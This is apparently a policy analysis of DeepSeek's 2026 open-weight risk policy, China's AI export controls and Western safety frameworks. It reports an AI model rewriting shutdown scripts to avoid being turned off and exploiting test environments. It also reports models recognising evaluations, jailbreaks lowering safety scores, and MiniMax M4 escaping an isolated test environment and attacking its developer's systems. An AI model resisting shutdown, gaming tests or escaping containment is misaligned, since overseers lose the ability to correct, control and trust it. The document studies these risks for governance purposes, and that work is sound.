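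In the same month, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, with a long supplement. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a passage on the training data for V3-Base, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those answers indirectly. In safety tests also covered in the supplement, DeepSeek rated R1 by itself as moderately safe, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the company's filters. The 2026 policy puts much more emphasis on that difference.

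*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, cites a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks and kept the results private. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the scope and timing of the evaluation are unknown. Chang and Hsiao link the secrecy to the Chinese authorities' caution, which encourages companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If that was DeepSeek's reason in 2025, it was less of an obstacle by November 2026, when an outside group published a detailed and partly unflattering assessment that DeepSeek had paid for.

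### Concordia AI's assessment

For the assessment, Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with and without guardrails and compared it with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The testers ran standard benchmarks and attacked the model, adapting their methods to its responses. They checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the model's training data and read the test logs for signs of cheating.

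| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and could help with laboratory troubleshooting or reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Knows a good deal of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the strongest model tested |
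| Harmful manipulation | Makes attempts that are easier to spot than its predecessor's, and avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often, though still less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight model and the best closed model in all five areas. Its behaviour was more worrying. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

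Jailbreak prompts that attackers adapted to the model's defences also lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but people who download the weights lose that protection.

The true rates in the shutdown test could be higher or lower than reported, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this and some other well-known tests. Fangcun AI's 39 percent for a later DeepSeek model may not confirm Concordia AI's result, since both groups reported signs of test awareness and their results could share the same flaw. The difference between 40 and 12 percent is probably more reliable than either number alone, provided the model recognised the test about equally often in both conditions.

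Some capability scores could also be too high, because the model tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts but considered the tendency worth monitoring.

The testers had black-box access through an API, so they could see the model's answers but not its internal workings. They could measure how often the model refused requests, but they could not test how it would behave if someone retrained its weights.

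DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but the 40 percent figure suggests that Concordia AI did not withhold embarrassing findings. The timing is a bigger problem than the payment. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August, according to the IT news article *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), and Concordia AI published its assessment on 26 November. The findings could warn users and help DeepSeek with its next model, but they came too late to affect the decision to release this one.

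### Two channels and three tiers

The policy appeared a week later. The fullest Chinese press account, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) from the business news outlet Yicai, reports that DeepSeek assesses its hosted service (the website and API) separately from open-weight releases. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that each release channel needs its own approval, so a model cleared for the website does not automatically qualify for download.

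DeepSeek assesses four areas in both channels: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three kinds of test: capability tests, which measure what a model can do; propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do; and tests of how well safeguards work. Two models equally able to deceive their supervisor would do equally well on a capability test, but very differently on a propensity test if one rarely tried and the other tried whenever a task became difficult.

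Every model that DeepSeek plans to release as open weights must be tested in all four areas without the filters that protect the hosted service. Officials already get unfiltered accounts when they review a chatbot for filing, but those reviews focus on content. DeepSeek will now extend unfiltered testing to hacking and weapons.

For each area, DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers. The table combines the accounts in ChinaTechNews and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

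| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, unguarded tests, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
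| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

The Concordia AI assessment illustrates a problem with basing the tier on capability. V4 Pro 0813 was weaker than the best open-weight model in every area, so it would apparently be L1 throughout. DeepSeek could then publish its weights without a red-line analysis or a committee decision, even though the unguarded model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases. The propensity tests should reveal this behaviour, and DeepSeek could still decide that the model had failed its safety assessment, but the published accounts of the policy give no rate of shutdown interference that would count as failure. Concordia AI itself warned that a model with less dangerous capabilities is not necessarily safer to deploy.

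ChinaTechNews repeats a description of DeepSeek's policy as China's first frontier risk policy tailored to open-weight distribution. This is fair if it means the first such policy by a developer for its own models, but Concordia AI and Z.AI had already published general guidance on open weights in November.

### A model that is weak in chemistry and strong in hacking

Suppose DeepSeek trains a new coding model and wants to publish its weights. The scores below are invented because DeepSeek has not published a formula for combining test results.

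| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 60 | 80 | L3 |

The policy treats chemistry and biology as one area, so the example assumes that the model is weak in both. If it knew little chemistry but a lot of virology, DeepSeek would have to decide whether the stronger subject set the tier. The example also assumes that the model is L1 for manipulation and loss of control. It would then go through roughly these steps:

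1. **Testing.** DeepSeek runs the model without filters in all four areas and compares it with current rivals.
2. **Choosing the conditions.** The chemistry result alone would allow a standard release. But nobody can publish the chemistry part of a model and keep back the hacking part, so the L3 conditions apply to the weights as a whole.
3. **Red-line analysis.** Staff estimate what an attacker could do with an unguarded copy, and how far that is from an unacceptable outcome. They also consider benefits to defenders, such as a hospital that could use the model to check its own software without sending data to an outside company.
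4. **Committee decision.** If the remaining risk is far enough below the red line, DeepSeek records the margin internally and the ethics committee can approve the release.
5. **Release or changes.** An approved model comes with a statement in its model card, the document that describes it to users, listing the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability.

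Meanwhile, DeepSeek could offer the same model through its website if the separate assessment for that channel was satisfactory. Customers might use it there for months while the weights stayed private. This flexibility is one of the policy's best features, because it lets the company earn money from an expensive model without publishing the weights.

Removing the dangerous capability would be difficult. Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, so a model with no hacking ability might be a much worse coding assistant. People who downloaded the safer version could also try to retrain it to restore the missing skill.

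### When rivals release stronger models

DeepSeek's tiers are relative, so a model can move down a tier without becoming less dangerous. If the coding model scored 70 for cyberattacks instead of 82, it would be L2, because its score would be above the open-weight model's 60 and below the closed model's 80. But if another company released an open-weight model that scored 75 before DeepSeek made its decision, DeepSeek's model would become L1. It would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although an attacker could do the same damage with it.

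There is a sensible argument for this, since an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains less from DeepSeek's weaker one, and holding it back would deprive honest users. But the attacker might still prefer DeepSeek's model if it were cheaper to run or refused fewer requests. The argument becomes dangerous if every developer relies on it. Moonshot could justify a release by pointing to DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek could then justify its next release by pointing to Moonshot's, so open models might pass a red line in small steps. DeepSeek could even point to its own previous release if that were the strongest open-weight model.

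Progress by closed models can lower the level assigned to a DeepSeek model. If the leading closed model improved from 80 to 90, the original coding model, with its score of 82, would fall from L3 to L2. Yet that improvement would do little to make DeepSeek's weights safer to publish, because most attackers cannot run the closed model without its owner's filters and account checks. The consequences are milder here because L2 still requires a red-line analysis and committee approval.

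A second difficulty is deciding which closed models to count. According to ChinaTechNews, the comparison is with leading models available through an API. Anthropic had limited who could use its strongest hacking model, and a company might offer such a model only to a few security firms. Counting that model would raise the L3 threshold and give DeepSeek more room to publish, even though almost nobody could use the model.

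The L3 conditions may rarely apply for now because CAISI found V4 Pro to be far behind the leading American models, though a model can be further ahead in one risk area than it is overall. L1 and L2 are therefore likely to matter more. DeepSeek could fix their main weakness by doing a red-line analysis for every open release. This would cost more, but the company would notice if the whole open-weight field had become too dangerous.

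### The ethics committee and the national rules

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee oversees the policy and decides on open-weight releases at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

DeepSeek had to arrange some form of ethics review anyway, because the national measures of April 2026 require AI developers to set up a committee or use an outside review service. According to CSET's introduction to an earlier draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, reviewers should confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the party-led social order. DeepSeek has also given its committee the job of deciding when a model is too dangerous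 to publish.

The committee's size of seven probably also comes from state rules. China's general measures on science and technology ethics review, which took effect in December 2023, require such a committee to have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. Yicai mentions outsiders only as occasional guests, so it is unclear whether any has a permanent seat. An outside member with a vote would be valuable because the other members all work for the company whose release they may have to stop.

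The table separates legal duties from DeepSeek's own choices.

| Step | Required by Chinese rules? |
|---|---|
| Filing the public chatbot with the CAC | Yes |
| Setting up an ethics committee or using an outside review service | Yes |
| Explaining to users how the models work | Partly, though not in as much detail as the *Nature* supplement |
| Commissioning and paying for Concordia AI's assessment | No known requirement |
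| Testing open-weight models for the four systemic risks | No known requirement |
| Setting the three tiers and publishing a summary of the policy | No known requirement |

Officials might have encouraged DeepSeek to publish the policy, but there is no public evidence that they did. Another possible explanation is the company's planned stock market listing, because investors may want to know how a company handles its largest risks before buying its shares.

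The policy draws partly on state-backed research. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its four areas are nearly the same as that framework's, with chemical risks added to biological ones. The press accounts do not mention a reference to TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, but DeepSeek knows the committee's work well. It helped draft TC260's generative AI standard and a guideline on AI applications that the committee issued in Nanning in May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026) lists Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei among the guideline's other drafters and calls it a "principle-based and reference technical document".

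DeepSeek's choice of framework therefore suggests that researchers influenced the company more than regulators did. The laboratory's red lines also suit release decisions better than TC260's grading principles do. Before the policy appeared, Concordia AI had co-written the framework, tested DeepSeek's model and received money from DeepSeek. Its expertise probably improved the policy, but another organisation would be better placed to judge how well it works.

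### State investors without votes

In November 2026, company records showed 31 new backers in a partnership that owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Two of them are the state-owned telecommunications companies China Mobile and China Telecom. The Chinese press reported that this funding round, DeepSeek's second, raised RMB 105.5 billion (about $16 billion), though DeepSeek had not commented on the amount when 刘 (2026) described the records in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*.

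State investors provided about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to a summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* by the Chinese technology site 智东西. The national AI investment fund contributed RMB 1 billion to each round.

These sums do not buy large holdings in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each backer's share of the partnership, and multiplying that share by 17.265 percent gives that backer's indirect share of DeepSeek.

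| State-linked backer | Share of the partnership | Indirect share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Vehicle linked to China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| Vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 0.33% |
| Total | 24.87% | 4.29% |

Second-round investors have no votes. The partnership's managing partner is a company 99 percent owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. 杨 reports that investors who asked for better terms had almost no room to negotiate, and that at least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure. If state money had come with control over releases, DeepSeek would probably have been more accommodating.

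The national AI fund may have some voting power in DeepSeek. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) reports that the fund was the only outside investor to receive votes in the first funding round, and links them to decisions on computing power. The same article says Liang holds 100 percent of the votes, which is hard to reconcile with the fund having any, and notes that nobody had officially confirmed the terms. A vote on computing power could affect what DeepSeek trains, but it would not obviously let the fund block a release.

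The state has stronger ways to influence DeepSeek than these shares. The CAC can refuse to clear DeepSeek's public services. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. A listing there needs approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, and a company waiting for that approval has good reason to avoid a public scandal over safety, whoever owns its shares.

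### What DeepSeek has not promised

The policy sets no fixed numerical limits and instead relies on expert judgement to decide how close a model is to a red line. DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models. These details come from ChinaTechNews and deserve some caution, because the same outlet wrongly places the company in Beijing. However, they are consistent with the other reports, according to which DeepSeek keeps the record of the margin internally.

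Leaving out numbers is defensible because benchmarks go out of date quickly and a published threshold would tempt developers to train a model to score just below it. A full account of what a model can do with a virus might also help someone trying to cause harm. But DeepSeek could publish the general size of the margin, the tests it used and any disagreement within the committee without revealing dangerous details. Without that information, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a decision to publish an L3 model was careful.

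DeepSeek has not given any outside body power to enforce the policy. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes the company describing it as an internal framework designed to evolve. DeepSeek can therefore revise the tiers itself. It promises to keep the teams that evaluate models organisationally independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to change a test result. But both sides answer to the same leadership, and product staff can sit on the committee that makes the final decision. 刘 questions how strictly AI companies will follow such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

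The conditions in the press accounts also apply mainly to releases. DeepSeek says the policy covers a model's whole life cycle, but the committee's reported veto is over releasing open weights. A powerful model that the company used only for its own research would not be subject to that veto or to the filing rules.

DeepSeek has promised that future releases will include a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, so outsiders can check whether the next model card contains one. But DeepSeek could keep this promise by listing four risk areas and adding a sentence saying that the risks were acceptable, which would tell users very little about the model.

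## Release limits at other Chinese developers and the new export controls

Several of DeepSeek's rivals also limited the release or abilities of their models in the second half of 2026. Z.ai (Zhipu) delayed releasing the weights of a model, Moonshot AI trained a model without hacking material, and MiniMax reserved some of a model's abilities for selected institutions. In October the government proposed export controls on AI technology that are more lenient toward open releases than many developers had feared.

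| Developer | Stated reason | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 became better at hacking than expected | Kept the weights back for more safety tests | 14 to 28 August |
| Moonshot AI | Open weights should not advance the frontier of hacking | Left cyber data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | Built into the model |
| MiniMax | M4 showed advanced hacking skills in tests | Reduced some abilities in the public version and delayed the weights | Weights due within weeks, no end date for the other limit |
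| ByteDance | Not reported | Set up a new safety department | Open-ended |
| Alibaba and Tencent | To curb misuse | Reported restrictions, without details | Not reported |

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights, saying it wanted to strengthen the model's protections first. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that, according to the model card, cyber skills developed faster than the company expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai's own scores rose more for exploiting software flaws than for finding them. On a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, the score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4.

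Accounts differ on who could use the model during the delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, while *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) says subscribers to Z.ai's coding service already had access. Both could be true if partners had fuller access than subscribers.

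Z.ai also tested the model with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This is good evidence that the model can help defenders, but it does not show how easily a criminal could get past the model's refusals.

The company added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with the model when someone downloads its weights. Later tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that the delay did not make refusals reliable.

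IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.ai saying it spent two extra weeks on a full safety evaluation. In the quoted statement, Z.ai does not say which result would have led it to keep the weights private for longer. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so a small hosting company would not need one, even if its customers were careless.

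The delay still set a precedent. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Anthropic had provided an example of this kind of staged release that spring. Fasano and colleagues describe how it first gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

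### Moonshot's missing data and MiniMax's separate edition

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training material and the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. By 3 December the model was the best available for download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so removing the data had not prevented it from leading other downloadable models in general ability.

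Unlike a filter, this measure still applies after someone downloads the weights. But retraining could restore the missing skill, and a person or model that is good at programming can work out some attacks without specific training. The company's announcement, as reported, doesn't give scores with and without the data. If the British and American institutes repeated their Kimi K3 tests on the new model, the results would roughly show how much the change achieved.

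Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish a model that was better at hacking than every other open model without departing from this aim. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the limit would also move whenever a rival released a stronger model.

MiniMax reported the most alarming test results. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, summarises what the company found while testing and training M4:

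- The model could break modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes for which nobody had publicly reported a break.
- It found and repaired many unknown, serious flaws in widely used open-source code.
- It could combine flaws to escape an isolated test environment, gain greater control of outside computers and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure.

The last finding led MiniMax to strengthen its own defences. Ma does not say whether testers had asked M4 to attack the company's systems. If they had, the result mainly concerns misuse. If M4 attacked them unprompted, this was also an early case of loss of control, and limiting access to trustworthy users would not be enough to prevent another.

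MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4 and will offer them separately to a few "compliant domestic research institutions". TrustList's product listing, *MiniMax M4*, says these are cybersecurity capabilities and that the institutions will receive a separate Cyber edition. It also says that M4 launched on 3 December through a paid API and that the company will publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations. Neither account identifies the evaluators or says who decides which institutions are compliant.

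### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

Much less is public about the largest companies. Concordia AI reported in its 15 October newsletter that ByteDance had a new safety department. A ByteDance subsidiary signed the industry alliance's commitments in 2024, which included a promise to set up a safety team, so the department may partly be a late attempt to keep that promise. Its value will depend on whether it can delay a launch and on which meaning of *anquan* its managers have in mind.

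Ma says only that Alibaba and Tencent have "reportedly" disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, which is not enough to show that either company has limited a release. The article also has a political purpose, since it presents Chinese companies as responsible and criticises Anthropic's chief executive, so its general claims need more support than its specific account of M4.

### What the export controls cover

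On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), cites the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

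The proposal would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would also restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, requiring exporters to get a licence. In published answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry warned that "non-state actors" could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. It also said most AI technology could still leave China freely.

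For technology on the restricted list, the treatment depends on how a company takes it abroad.

| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights or research already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishing new weights | Automatic licence or similar simplified treatment |
| Access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
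| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Covered |

New open-weight releases therefore fall under the controls if they contain listed technology, but the ministry promises that companies can basically export as soon as they report, which leaves little time for a safety review. Under these terms, the controls would probably not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, even if officials had classified it as vulnerability-discovery technology.

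The prohibited category is harder to apply. A general-purpose model that writes good code can also write malware, and the answers to reporters do not explain when such a model becomes a prohibited technology. The category would cover only specialised malware generators if read narrowly, but a broad reading could block the open release of almost any strong coding model, which would contradict the ministry's stated support for open source.

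### Registering a model

Companies already have to register listed technology before exporting it, and this temporary duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Suppose a Hangzhou developer wants to license a model to a Malaysian bank, which will run it on its own servers. The company would go through these steps:

1. **Check the list.** The company decides for itself whether the model contains a listed technology.
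2. **Check the transaction.** Registration applies to selling technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring its owner or controller to foreign hands. The ministry can add other cases. The bank's contract is a licence for use abroad, so it counts.
3. **Fill in the form.** On the ministry's online platform, the company enters details of itself and the bank, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value.
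4. **Apply for a licence later if necessary.** Once the revised catalogue is in force, similar deals involving restricted technology would need a licence.

The main items on the form do not include safety test results, so officials would learn who was receiving the model and at what price, but not whether it helped people build weapons.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to state television reported the first registrations. It said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said that companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual", Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

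### Whether open releases can continue

In the headline of its 29 October newsletter, Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight". The quick registrations and the ministry's promise of automatic licences support that view.

Catherine Thorbecke is more wary. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), she argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. Her view is compatible with Concordia AI's headline about what the controls do, because she is warning about what they make possible. Officials now have a list, a registration system and a legal route to stricter licensing, so they could make open releases wait for approval without building a new system.

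Earlier discussions included much stricter options. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the proposal, describes closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that began in June under the Commerce Ministry. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. For open weights, the October proposal is much closer to light registration.

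The controls also had motives besides safety. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported in July that officials were considering measures against foreign takeovers of technology start-ups, amid growing competition with the United States. The registration rule on foreign owners fits that aim, but it would not stop criminals in any country from downloading published weights.

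### The Chinese debate on open weights

Much of the case for open weights is economic. An analysis in Tech Policy Press points out that people who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may buy more from Chinese cloud companies, and that open releases help start-ups attract investors and talent. Open releases also suit companies that lack chips, because customers can run the models on their own computers. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, adds that open models carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries and widen the market for Chinese chips. MiniMax, for example, designed M4 to run efficiently on hardware from Huawei and Alibaba's chip company.

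Developers also defend openness on safety grounds. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argued in July that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A month later, his company held back GLM-5.3's weights. The two positions may be compatible, because a short delay can give defenders time to repair software before everyone has the model. Moonshot similarly argues that open models help organisations inspect old systems that receive little attention.

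TC260's framework and the 2025 *Science* article, however, raise concerns about misuse and about copies that developers cannot repair. Openness also helps defenders most where they can act on what they find, which limits Moonshot's point about old systems. A hospital with outdated software may have nobody who can run an AI security check, while a criminal needs to find only one flaw.

A Trivium China discussion on the Sinica Podcast describes the state as balancing three concerns: how competitive Chinese models are, what they mean for cybersecurity, and whether people can control them. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought regulation might change as Chinese models approached the frontier. The Jamestown Foundation thinks officials may introduce "tiered governance", which would treat different models differently.

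The October proposal goes partway towards that by separating prohibited, restricted and freely exportable technology. It does not set a level of biological or cyber capability above which a developer must keep weights private, and for now the companies set their own release thresholds. Liu Wei, a Beijing professor quoted by Ma, describes the companies' new limits as "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds for frontier systems".

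### Why the limits appeared in 2026

State pressure is a plausible explanation, especially for Z.ai. The company had been in talks with the Commerce Ministry for up to two months when it delayed GLM-5.3. But the delay was two weeks, which would be short if officials had objected strongly to the release, and there is no public record of an instruction.

Moonshot made its announcement eight days after the draft controls appeared, but it had probably decided to remove the data before then, because a company has to do that before or during training. It could still have known the controls were coming, because the ministry consulted major companies in advance.

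Of these limits, MiniMax's is the most consistent with state influence. Safety alone does not explain why only domestic institutions qualify, since a security laboratory in Singapore could be as careful as one in Shanghai. The company may have wanted to avoid exporting technology that the draft would restrict or prohibit. But it may simply find Chinese institutions easier to vet, and neither Ma nor TrustList reports that an official set the condition.

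The models' growing capability explains more of what happened. All three companies with documented limits applied them to cyber capabilities, the area in which Z.ai and MiniMax had reported large gains or dangerous test results. Outside testers had also measured rapid progress, and AI agents from American laboratories had recently escaped test environments and attacked real systems. The evidence is weakest for Moonshot, whose reported announcement gave an aim but no test result that prompted it. Greater capability also cannot explain why Z.ai thought two weeks were enough.

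Commercial motives probably played a smaller part, though Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 while nobody could download it, and MiniMax is doing the same with M4. Z.ai's licence also puts its extra condition on very large companies, which are the most able to compete with its paid service. But a fortnight is not long to earn extra revenue, and MiniMax says a shortage of computing power constrains its work, which limits how many paying customers it could serve. Moonshot's decision is even harder to explain commercially, because the company removed a skill that some customers would pay for. Subscription figures from before and after Z.ai released the weights would help show whether it had a commercial motive, and the price of the Cyber edition would be a useful clue to MiniMax's.

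## Comparison with commitments and laws in the United States and Europe

Safety frameworks at American and European AI companies began as voluntary policies, but several governments now require them. California makes large developers publish and follow a framework. The European Union can fine developers that neglect the systemic risks of their models, and New York and Illinois will add their own rules in January 2027. Contrasting state-directed promises in China with purely private ones in the West would therefore be a mistake.

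### What three American companies promise

METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Of the twelve policies on its December 2025 list, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight set conditions for halting a model's development. The table combines METR's excerpts from three policies with criticisms from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

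| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | "High": meaningful help for novices with a known threat. "Critical": helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one | Help that lets people with low to medium resources cause extra harm on a severe scale |
| Other dangers covered | Chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
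| Response | Stronger security and limits on use | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards, with security levels matched to the danger |
| Main criticism | Weakened its promise to pause | Leaders can overrule the safety advisory group | Unclear who can stop a release against the leadership's wishes |

The Anthropic thresholds come from version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced with version 3.0.

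If tests showed that a new model could help a biology student make a known virus, the model would meet OpenAI's High threshold, and the company would need strong safeguards before release. DeepSeek would first compare the model with its rivals and apply the lowest of its three tiers if a stronger open-weight model already existed. OpenAI's threshold stays the same when another company releases a dangerous model, which seems safer, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework also leaves room to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. This makes the two policies more similar, although DeepSeek compares itself with rivals routinely and OpenAI may do so as an exception.

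Other companies have also made their promises depend on what rivals do. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if necessary, and now promises to consider a pause in light of competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own. The Chinese industry alliance's pledge never included a promise to withhold a model. American companies still promise more than the alliance does, but the difference is smaller than it was in 2024.

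The American companies have a clearer lead in testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek has promised to test open-weight models without its filters, but press accounts of its policy do not mention also removing the refusal training. A helpful-only test better shows what a criminal could get by retraining downloaded weights, so DeepSeek arguably needs it more than OpenAI does.

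None of the nine companies in the index, including the leaders, ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. This is the most direct way to measure how much the model helps a novice.

Most thresholds are also descriptions rather than numbers. xAI's policy is an exception, and METR singles it out for emphasizing quantitative benchmarks. Yet the index's reviewers considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connects a high score to a release decision. A numerical threshold in DeepSeek's policy would be similarly ineffective unless someone were required to act when a model crossed it.

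### From company policy to legal duty

The main laws differ in how much they leave to the developer.

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Test models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risk, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
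| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit date comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If a company breaks its published commitments, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The framework must also cover risks from models used only internally, which China's 2023 rules for generative AI do not cover. The law's main weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. A cautious company with strict thresholds takes on more legal risk than a careless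 one with vague thresholds, so the law may discourage the precise commitments that would be most useful.

The EU deals with this problem partly through its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding, so a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. Under the code's rule on risk tiers, which METR quotes, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one that the model has not reached.

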